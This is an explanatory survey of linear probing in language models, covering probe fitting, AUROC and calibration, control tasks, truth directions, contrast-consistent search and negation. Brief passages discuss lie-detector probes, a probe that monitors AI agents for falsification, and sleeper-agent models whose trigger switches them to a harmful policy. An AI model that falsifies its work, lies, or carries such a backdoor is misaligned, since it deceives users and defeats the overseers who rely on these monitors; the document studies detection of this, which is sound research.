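# Linear probes for truth, semantic entropy and toxicity in language models: what hidden states have been shown to reveal

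## Hidden states, linear probes and how a probe is scored

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to learn whether they carry information about some property. Much of the probing research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, concerns truth, the model's uncertainty and toxicity (insulting, hateful or threatening text). A language model writes false sentences as fluently as true ones. If its activations differ between the two, a probe could flag false sentences with almost no extra computation and without a second model to check them.

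Belinkov's (2021) critical survey, *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the classifiers their name. They fitted a probe at every layer of several image-recognition networks and compared the probes to thermometers, because they measure the network without changing it. In one network, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. A later layer cannot hold more information about the picture than the layer that feeds it, so the error falls because the information becomes easier for a weighted sum to pick out. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed that a high score can come more from the probe than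 from the network, and much of Belinkov's survey concerns that problem.

### From text to hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a tokenizer described in *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers have two parts. The first part, attention, moves information between positions in the text. For example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both sport and animals, then lose the animal features if "baseball" appears earlier in the passage. The second part, a small feed-forward network usually called an MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately.

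Both parts add their output to the existing vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer ℓ as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

The residual stream is the vector that every layer reads from and adds to. A hidden state, also called an activation, is the value of that vector for one token after one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

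Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model that many probing studies use, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 320 hidden states, or about 1.3 million numbers. Most probes use only one of these hidden states.

### Fitting a probe

The experimenter first needs labelled examples. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, took 1,594 statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. They ran each statement through the model and saved the hidden state at the closing full stop. They then fitted a probe on 1,116 of the statements and tested it on the other 478, repeating this at every layer.

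Researchers often use the hidden state at the full stop because each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last position has access to the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that when they used the last word instead of the punctuation, the main variation in the hidden states sometimes reflected the word itself. Statements ending in "China", for example, formed a cluster whether or not they were true. For longer texts, a researcher can average the hidden states over all tokens, or score every token and combine the scores. Scoring every token can show where in an answer a problem occurs, but the labels usually describe the whole text, so they may not fit individual tokens.

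Choosing the best layer by its score on the test data can inflate a probe's result, because in a model with 32 layers, one may score well by chance. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) avoids this by selecting the layer through cross-validation, which means fitting the probe on four fifths of the data, scoring it on the remaining fifth, and rotating. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, report the best layer on each test set, which is more lenient, although they also found that a median of eight layers scored within the statistical error of the best. Their data split is stricter than most. They pair every medical question with one right and one wrong answer and keep both in either the training set or the test set, so no test question appears in training.

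The most common probe is logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w·h is the sum of the entries of the hidden state h, each multiplied by its own weight. Fitting the probe means finding the weights w and the offset b that make the training labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. The weight vector w is the probe's direction, an axis in the space of hidden states along which it separates the two classes.

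A difference-of-means probe, which Marks and Tegmark call a mass-mean probe, needs no fitting by trial and error. Its direction is the mean hidden state of one class minus the mean of the other:

w = mean(true) − mean(false)

Mishra and colleagues put its dividing line halfway between the two class means. A made-up example, in which each hidden state has only two numbers, shows how the two probes can differ.

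| Statement | Hidden state | Logistic score, w = (1, −1), b = 0 | Difference-of-means score, w = (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, true | (3, 2) | 1 | 6 |
| B, true | (−1, −2) | 1 | −2 |
| C, false | (1, 2) | −1 | 2 |
| D, false | (−3, −2) | −1 | −6 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the difference-of-means direction is (2, 0). Truth raises the first number by one and falsehood lowers it by one. Some other feature, say sentence length, moves both numbers up or down together by two. Logistic regression subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the length effect. It classifies all four statements correctly, with p = 0.73 for the true ones and 0.27 for the false ones. The difference-of-means probe uses only the first number, so it gets B and C wrong.

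Now suppose that in new data, length affects only the second number. The true statements are at (1, 2) and (1, −2), and the false ones at (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). The difference-of-means probe classifies all four correctly. The logistic probe, which still subtracts the second number from the first, scores them −1, 3, −3 and 1, and gets two wrong. Its boundary was better in-distribution (on data like the training data) but is worse out-of-distribution (on data that differ from it). Marks and Tegmark describe this weakness of logistic regression and use the plain difference of means when testing on a different dataset. For test data like the training data, they first multiply the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which tilts the boundary much as logistic regression does.

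### Ranking, thresholds and calibration

Most studies score a probe by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. For example, if three true items score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false items score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the true item scores higher in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 0.5 is chance level, 1 is perfect, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score negative examples above positive ones.

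AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose that on new data every score s becomes 0.5 + s/2. The six scores are now 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70 for the true items, and 0.80, 0.65 and 0.60 for the false ones. Their order is the same, so the AUROC is still 0.89. But a user who calls everything above 0.5 true now calls all six items true, so the probe is useless as a yes-or-no test at that cutoff.

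*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports an audit of compliance detectors over 20 domains, with each domain's probe and threshold applied to every other domain. The AUROC was 0.952 within a domain and 0.943 across domains, so the probe's direction transferred almost intact. The thresholds transferred less well. A threshold set to give 5% false alarms in its own domain gave a median of 7% in other domains, but 26–31% at the 95th percentile of domain pairs.

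A few labelled examples from the new setting can often correct a probe's threshold, but this may barely improve on a trivial rule. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tests a probe that predicts whether the footage a video question-answering model has seen so far contains enough evidence to answer. In seven of the twelve test settings, only 13–29% of clips were "ready", but the original threshold of 0.5 classified almost all clips as ready. Refitting the threshold on eight labelled videos closed 92.7% of the accuracy gap to the best possible threshold. However, even the best threshold improved accuracy by at most 0.028 over always answering "not ready". The probe's AUROC in these settings was 0.65–0.76, which is high enough to help choose between clips but hardly enough to classify them.

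A monitor for mostly harmless traffic must raise few false alarms, and a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many harmful cases under that constraint. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs; at 1%, it caught 18.9%. AUROC averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless examples, while the detection rate at a strict threshold depends on how the harmful examples compare with the few highest-scoring harmless ones.

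Calibration is a separate requirement. About 80% of the items that a probe scores at 0.8 should be true. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the scores into bins and averages the gaps between each bin's mean score and its actual share of positives. In the toy example, multiplying the logistic weights by three would keep the ranking the same but raise p for the true statements from 0.73 to 0.95, so we can't tell from the direction alone how much confidence is warranted. Mishra and colleagues found that the raw scores of their medical probes were severely miscalibrated. The standard remedy is Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve from raw scores to probabilities on held-out labelled examples. It preserves the order, and hence the AUROC, but the calibration carries over to later data only to the extent that the data resemble those examples. In the compliance audit, the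 calibration error of a Platt-scaled probe rose from 0.023 within a domain to 0.156 across domains.

Good calibration does not show that a probe is useful either. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out that a constant prediction can look well calibrated merely because it matches the share of positives. If half the statements in a dataset are true, a probe that always outputs 0.5 has no calibration error but cannot distinguish true statements from false ones.

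### Four labels, and lying

A probe learns whatever its labels mark, and the literature uses similar words for quite different labels.

| Probe | What the label describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Truth probe | A statement the model reads | "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is false, whoever wrote it |
| Accuracy probe | The model's own answer | Asked for the capital, the model writes "Sydney", which is incorrect |
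| Semantic entropy probe | The spread of meanings over several sampled answers | Five samples name Sydney and five name Canberra, so uncertainty is high |
| Toxicity probe | A text the model reads or writes | A sentence calling the people of Sydney vermin is toxic, even if it names the right capital |

A model can be certain and still inaccurate, as when it gives the same wrong answer, "Sydney", ten times out of ten. Truth and accuracy are easier to confuse, because probes for both can use the same hidden state. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), a model judges whether a program is correct, and two probes use the hidden state from which it produces its verdict. One predicts whether the program is correct, and the other predicts whether the verdict is correct. If the model rejects a faulty program, the program is incorrect but the verdict is correct.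 How often the two labels agree depends on the model's verdicts, from always if it approves every program to never if it rejects every program.

None of the four labels identifies lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual definition, that a speaker lies by stating something it believes to be false. A model that is mistaken about the capital of Australia makes a false statement without lying, and a speaker with mistaken beliefs can lie by saying something true. A model can also make a false statement because it is following instructions. In Marks and Tegmark's example, a model told to answer incorrectly places Paris in Egypt. It has done what it was told, and nobody need be deceived.

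Labeling a statement as a lie therefore requires some account of what the model believes. von Klinski and colleagues treat an answer as the model's belief if the model gives it consistently in its default assistant role, with no incentive to lie. They sample five answers to each question, drop the questions where the model disagrees with the facts, and label later contradictions of the default answer as lies. This is workable, but it relies on a choice of definition that counts a model playing a flat-earther as lying. They defend that choice on safety grounds, since the user receives the same false claim whether or not the model is playing a role.

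### What a good score leaves open

A probe with a high AUROC detects some feature that correlates with the label in the test data, but that feature may not be the one the probe is named after. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists features that truth and deception probes have detected by mistake, including negation, the probability of the text, and style. In Marks and Tegmark's statements placing cities in countries, for example, truth and the probability that the model assigns to the text correlate at 0.85, so a probe for probable text would look like a truth probe. In the negated versions ("The city of Paris is not in France"), the correlation is −0.63, and the same probe would tend to label true statements false and false statements true.

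Poulis and colleagues observed such a reversal at layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes fitted on plain city statements scored almost perfectly on held-out statements of the same kind but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers. For lie detection, a control experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) used inserted replies that stated no value, so the replies could not differ in whether the model was lying. The probes still separated the honest from the deceptive instructions. A probe that scores well on lie detection may therefore have detected only the instruction to lie.

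A probe can also score well because of its own training, even if the network has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio attached probes to a small digit-recognition network before it was trained, when its weights were random, and the probes' error still fell from 8% to 2% across the early layers. The random transformations had put the images in a form that a linear classifier could use.

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure a probe's capacity to memorise. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech. They also trained probes to predict randomly assigned tags, with each word keeping the same tag wherever it appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the accuracy on parts of speech minus the accuracy on random tags.

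| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The more powerful probe gains a tenth of a point on the real task and memorises nearly everything on the random one. This is the main reason for preferring linear probes, because less of their success can be attributed to the probe itself. The control also changed a comparison between layers. ELMo's second layer had slightly lower accuracy (96.6) but higher selectivity (31.4) than the first, which suggests that part of the first layer's lead in accuracy arose because word identity was easier to read from it.

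Control tasks are hard to apply to statements, as Belinkov notes of sentence-level properties in general. When the labels are random tags assigned to words, a probe can memorise them and score well on the test set because the same words recur there. A statement usually appears only once, so a probe fitted on shuffled labels should score about 0.5 on held-out statements. If it scores higher, something has leaked between training and test. A more informative control assigns random labels to whatever structure the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns them to positions in a chain of reasoning, where later steps succeed at different rates from earlier ones. It also uses a second control, which shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. The real probes beat this second control by an average of 0.284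 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another.

However, testing a probe on shuffled labels does not reveal whether it relies on a feature correlated with truth, such as sentence length. Shuffling removes the label's correlation with length as well as with truth, so a probe that relies on length passes the check. Only test data in which length is not correlated with truth can detect the problem.

Comparing a probe with baselines shows whether the hidden states add anything to evidence that is easier to obtain. Mishra and colleagues compared their probe with three signals from the model's output. It beat two of them, the uncertainty of the generated words and the agreement between repeated answers, by 6–11 AUROC points. It only matched the third, the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether the answer is correct.

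A probe can find the right feature even if the model does not use it, because a hidden state may carry information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. To test whether the model uses a feature, researchers have to change the hidden state and observe the output. They can remove the probe's direction, for instance, or add a direction during a run, which is called steering. Belinkov describes two early attempts with different results. Giulianelli and colleagues found that adjusting hidden states according to a probe for grammatical number improved a model's handling of number agreement. Elazar and colleagues removed properties that probes could decode easily, and often saw no large drop in the model's performance. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form that a weighted sum misses.

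A probe can detect dangerous behaviour without identifying anything the model uses to decide. Barez and colleagues describe a test on "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger in the prompt switches them to a harmful policy. The experimenters took the difference between the mean hidden states for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. That single direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99, and contrast pairs unrelated to the harmful behaviour can also work. The experimenters think the trigger moves the hidden states so far that many directions would separate the two groups. The reliability of such a detector therefore depends on the next dangerous model showing an equally large shift.

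## Experiments on written true and false statements

The most controlled way to look for a truth direction is to write short statements that are clearly true or clearly false and fit a probe to the hidden state at the last token. The experimenter chooses the wording, the topics and the share of true statements, and nobody has to grade a model's answers. Within a single list, truth often coincides with familiar phrasing or the absence of the word "not", so researchers have put much of their effort into test sets where truth varies independently of these features.

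### Testing on a topic the probe has not seen

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, assembled 6,084 statements, about half of them true, on cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They built the statements on the first five topics from tables of facts, pairing an entry with its own property to make a true statement ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and with a property from another row to make a false one ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). For the scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each, and removed 48 statements that at least one of two annotators questioned.

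Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers rather than a linear probe, and Hewitt and Liang's control tasks showed how much a network can memorise. To guard against this, Azaria and Mitchell trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not rely on what it had learned about cities when tested on animals. They also retrained it on shuffled labels. It fitted 86.4% of its training data with the real labels but only 62.5% with the shuffled ones, so it could not have memorised the whole set.

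| Topic tested | Accuracy, OPT-6.7b, layer 20 | Accuracy, LLaMA2-7b, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.3% | 92.2% |
| Inventions | 72.7% | 89.4% |
| Chemical elements | 62.0% | 69.4% |
| Animals | 60.6% | 77.7% |
| Companies | 81.2% | 86.6% |
| Scientific facts | 68.2% | 82.5% |
| Average | 71.0% | 83.0% |

These are the layers that did best on the same test topics, which inflates the averages somewhat. At the last layer the averages were 64.5% and 71.1%. Both baselines were still well below that. The same kind of classifier fitted to sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model, averaged 54%, so the wording alone revealed little about whether a statement was true. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with three or five labelled examples in the prompt, also gave 54%. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that cities and companies scored well because the models' training text covers them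 better than it covers elements and animals. That would fit a classifier that depends on what the model has learned, but they did not test this explanation.

The probability that a model assigns to a sentence is a poor substitute for the classifier's score, because longer sentences and rarer words lower that probability. OPT-6.7b gave "Humans don't need water" about 400,000 times the probability of "H2O is water, which is essential for humans". The classifier scored the first 0.03 and the second 0.90. Rare words also affected the classifier, which gave 0.99 to "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" but 0.05 to the same claim with the uncommon synonym "basketeer".

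Azaria and Mitchell argue that representing truth helps a language model predict the next word. Text that contains "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to go on to call this an old misconception, while text that contains "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to other planets. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) explores this argument with a toy model, a one-layer transformer trained on text in which true statements tend to appear alongside true ones and false alongside false. The network memorised the individual facts within a few steps. Over a much longer period it learned to separate true from false linearly, which reduced its prediction error. The paper also reports a matching pattern in pretrained language models. The toy model shows one way a truth direction can arise, but it cannot establish that large models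 develop one in the same way.

### Separating truth from probable text

Azaria and Mitchell compared their classifier with sentence probability on a few examples. Marks and Tegmark built their datasets around that comparison. They used LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and wrote statements from fixed templates. Several templates have a counterpart with "not" or with the opposite relation.

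| Dataset | Example | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of Baghdad is in China" (false) | Each country ends false statements about as often as true ones |
| Spanish translations | "The Spanish word 'imaginar' means 'to imagine'" (true) | A Spanish speaker removed ambiguous words |
| Number comparisons | "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" (false) | The set has all 1,980 ordered pairs of 45 numbers |
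| Conjunctions | Two city statements joined by "and" | Each half is true 71% of the time |
| "Likely" | Ordinary text that breaks off after a likely or unlikely word | The text is not factual, so there is no truth to detect |

The precautions remove cues that a probe could use instead of truth. For example, if the false countries were drawn evenly from the whole list, a statement ending in "China" would usually be true, because so many large cities are Chinese. In the conjunctions, each half is independently true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so both halves are true half the time. The set is therefore balanced, and a probe cannot do well by assuming that the halves agree.

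The "likely" set controls for probability. It holds 10,000 passages that LLaMA-13B generated, designed so that half end in the model's most likely next token and half in its hundredth most likely. A probe fitted to these passages learns to detect probable text and learns nothing about facts. It did well on the Spanish translations, where truth and log probability correlate at 0.95, but worse than chance on sets where the correlation is negative, such as the negated translations (−0.89).

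Probes fitted to real statements generalised much better. In the two larger models, probes trained on number comparisons in both directions classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, whichever fitting method Marks and Tegmark used. This is impressive because the two datasets share almost no vocabulary, but it is not decisive by itself because a detector of probable text also succeeds on the translations. The negated translations provide better evidence because such a detector fails on them. Most of the benefit of adding negated city statements to the training set came from improved accuracy on the negated translations.

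Results also depended on model size. Marks and Tegmark plotted hidden states along their main axes of variation. In the 7-billion-parameter model, number comparisons clustered by surface features such as the presence of "eighty". In the 13-billion model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 70-billion model, both kinds of comparison separated along the same direction. Difference-of-means probes did worse than logistic regression in the smallest model and matched it in the others. Shifting hidden states along the difference-of-means directions also changed the models' outputs more than using the logistic regression directions did.

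All three models belong to one family. The statements are also uncontroversial by design, so a direction that represents "commonly believed" or "easy to verify" rather than "true" would pass all of these tests, as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge.

### Finding a direction without labels

A truth probe would be most useful on questions that people cannot answer themselves, but people cannot supply labels for those questions. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had already proposed a method that needs no labels, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS relies on the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

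The method turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It takes the hidden state at the end of each text, then subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state. Without this normalisation, the easiest difference for a probe to find would be the last word. A linear probe followed by a sigmoid then gives p⁺, the probability that the "Yes" text is true, and p⁻, the same for the "No" text. Training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all questions:

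consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, and the second loss penalises this.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
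| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows have opposite answers but the same loss, so training does not determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy. A CCS probe therefore cannot score below 50%, which matters when comparing it with other methods.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, story endings and reading comprehension. The averages exclude one model, T0, because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. For the other five, contrast-consistent search (CCS) averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for their bias towards one option, and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. CCS scored only 61.7% on GPT-J, the one model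 in the set with the decoder-only design used by LLaMA and most later chatbots.

To test CCS when a model's output is misleading, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping that the model would imitate them. This had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. In that model at least, the hidden states still distinguished right from wrong answers after the output had become less reliable.

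Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, disputed the premise that few features other than knowledge would satisfy the two losses. Their first theorem shows that a probe can satisfy both by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. If h is 1 when the property holds and 0 when it doesn't, the probe can output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency loss is then (h − h)² = 0. The confidence loss is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is always zero, so this probe does as well on the two losses as a perfect truth probe.

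Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem covers probes whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. It shows that any such probe can be turned into one that classifies the questions in any other way and has the same loss. The new probe outputs 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ in place of p⁺ and p⁻ wherever the original probe disagrees with the desired classification. The loss stays the same provided that the confidence loss treats high and low probabilities symmetrically. The original confidence loss favours low probabilities, which Farquhar and colleagues corrected.

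These theorems concern all possible functions of the questions. A linear probe can express only some of them, and the hidden states may have no direction for the number of letters. The feature a CCS probe finds in practice depends on which features are prominent. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by giving film reviews to Chinchilla-70B, a large DeepMind model, and adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy at telling whether a review was positive dropped to 50%. Of 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights, a substantial number separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

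Real data rarely contain a feature as crude as the one in the first experiment. In a second experiment, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everybody copies, and gave her randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. When the prompt described her position only in general terms, almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the texts it applied to. The effect was weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, where the prompt had to repeat the opinion emphatically several times to produce a similarly clear result.

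Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS makes much the same predictions as a simpler procedure, which subtracts one hidden state of each pair from the other and takes the direction in which these differences vary most. The logic of negation thus seems to contribute little to the predictions. They depend mostly on the contrast pairs, which make the answer one of the largest remaining differences. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly describes the hidden assumption, which may be false, that knowledge is the next most salient feature once normalisation has removed the difference in wording.

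Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained contrast-consistent search (CCS) probes on LLaMA 30b, using plain statements paired with their negations. The losses were close to zero, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the probe gave an average of 0.97 to statements without a negation and 0.04 to statements with one, so it had learned to detect "not", which normalisation should have hidden. Marks and Tegmark also trained CCS probes, on city statements and number comparisons paired with their opposites. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, these generalised about as well as probes trained with labels. CCS can therefore work, but a low loss does not guarantee that the probe has found a feature that tracks truth, and without labels a user cannot easily check which feature it detects.

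### Statements containing "not"

Probes trained with labels also have trouble with negation. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for the 60-layer LLaMA 30b and got similar results on unseen topics. They then wrote negated versions of the scientific facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", about half of which were true.

| Layer | Facts | Negated facts, no negations in training | Negated facts, with facts and negated company statements in training |
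|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

The same test on company statements gave 43–56% accuracy without negations in training, and five of the six results overall were below chance. The last column is perhaps more damaging, because the classifier did little better than guessing even after seeing the positive version of every test statement and 550 examples of negation from another topic.

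An accuracy of 37% is more informative than one of 50%, because reversing every answer would give 63%. The hidden states therefore differ between true and false negated statements, but in roughly the opposite direction from the one the classifier learned. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler sought to explain this failure and found that true and false statements separate within a plane spanned by two directions. One, t_G, points from false to true regardless of the statement's grammar. The other, t_P, points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones.

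Write τ = +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p = +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out everything else that a hidden state contains, the account is

h = τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

For affirmative statements this becomes h = τ(t_G + t_P). The two directions always occur together, so a probe trained on affirmatives alone has no way of telling them apart. Its direction, up to a constant, is

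w = t_G + t_P

For negated statements, h = τ(t_G − t_P), and the same probe gives the score

w·h = τ(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The probe's performance on negated statements depends on whether t_G or t_P is longer. If t_G is longer, the probe classifies negated statements correctly, though with a smaller margin than before. If t_P is longer, it labels true negations as false. If the lengths are equal, all negated statements score zero, and the probe can't separate the true ones from the false ones.

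Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lies along each of the directions t_G and t_P. In a balanced dataset, the variation along a direction grows with the square of its length, so the two approximate shares can stand in for |t_G|² and |t_P|². If the directions are at right angles, the score on affirmative statements is τ(|t_G|² + |t_P|²).

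| Layer | t_G share | t_P share | Score, true affirmative | Score, true negation | Result on negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.48 | −0.28 | Reversed |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0 | Chance |

By layer 16, t_G accounts for more of the variation and t_P is weakening, so the score on true negations becomes positive. This matches the city probes, which reverse in layers 4 to 10 and later recover. The calculation predicts only the sign, not how close the AUROC comes to 0 or 1, which also depends on how much the hidden states vary for other reasons.

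t_P may represent whether the city and the country belong together, since the product τ·p equals +1 both for "Paris is in France", which is true and affirmative, and for "Paris is not in France", which is false and negated. In early layers, the probe may be detecting only this association, before the model has processed the "not". Marks and Tegmark had suggested such a "close association" feature for LLaMA-2-13B. In that model, city statements and their negations separated in opposite directions in early layers, at right angles around layer 12, and along a common axis later. The equation implies the same sequence. The cosine between the two axes is −0.28/0.48, or about −0.58, with the shares for layer 7, and 0 with those for layer 12.

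The remedy is to train on both affirmative and negated statements. Taking the difference of means over a balanced mixture cancels the polarity-sensitive direction t_P and leaves only the general truth direction t_G. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger and colleagues estimate both directions from labelled affirmative and negated statements. Their method classified simple statements with 94% accuracy. In scenarios where LLaMA3-8B-Instruct itself produces a lie after some preliminary context, it detected the lies with 95% accuracy (±2), compared with 79% (±8) for logistic regression and 73% (±12) for CCS.

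The direction t_G, learned from sentences about cities and animals, generalises far beyond them, but Bürger concedes that it could be a combination of several features that have varied together in the data so far. A later study by von Klinski, Bürger and colleagues gives some reason for caution, since it found that many of eight earlier probes fail when a model answers as a character with false beliefs.

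The plane also differs between layers. Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong, and Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing. Their account doesn't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because those classifiers used activations from the last layers of LLaMA 30b, where t_P should have faded, and still scored below chance. The two studies differ in the model, the classifier, the topics and the token, so it is hard to say which difference matters.

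### Counting and arithmetic

City statements require a model to recall one fact. Poulis and colleagues wrote nine tasks of increasing difficulty to find out what happens when the truth takes more work to establish. They fitted a logistic probe at every layer of four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b). Each task has between 1,000 and 2,000 statements, half of them true. False sums are off by at most ten so that they don't look absurd.

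| Task | Example or description | Variance along the probe's direction (Llama-3.1-8B, layer 25) |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | "The city of Paris is in France." | 17.0% |
| F1 | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | 13.6% |
| F2 | Two city statements joined by "and" | 29.3% |
| F3 | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." | 3.3% |
| F4 | The same kind of count over five cities | 1.1% |
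| F5 | Counts for two countries over six cities | 1.1% |
| A1 | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
| A2 | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.7% |
| A3 | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5% |

The factual tasks F0 to F3 became almost perfectly readable in early to middle layers. Arithmetic and the longer counts (F4 and F5) became readable only late, and less completely. The last column shows how much of all variation between hidden states lies along the truth direction, which is a sixth for a city statement and a hundredth or less for a sum. A small share does not by itself make a probe fail, since correct and incorrect A1 sums still separate visibly at layer 25.

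F3 is formally a counting task but behaves like the recall tasks, because with only two cities on the list, the model can check each one separately without counting. Poulis and colleagues varied the length of the list to find where the difficulty starts. The best AUROC dropped from about 1.0 with two cities to about 0.8 with three, and fell little further with four or five.

Transfer between tasks weakened in the same places. At layer 25 of the 8-billion Llama model, a probe trained on F0 generalised well to negations and conjunctions but poorly to the longer counts. Training on a harder task did not help. A probe trained on F3 scored only 0.57 on F4, while F4's own probe reached 0.82. Since F4's own probe could detect truth that well, the F3 probe must be using the wrong direction. A probe trained on A2 stayed below 0.65 on A3.

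Transfer in the other direction was surprisingly good, with a probe trained on one-step sums averaging an AUROC of 0.96 on the three recall tasks. "37 + 15 = 52" and "The city of Paris is in France" have no obvious surface feature in common, so this is good evidence for a direction common to simple truths of different kinds. Poulis and colleagues note that they vary difficulty within a domain, while Ying and colleagues vary the type of truth (empirical, logical or fictional) at similar difficulty.

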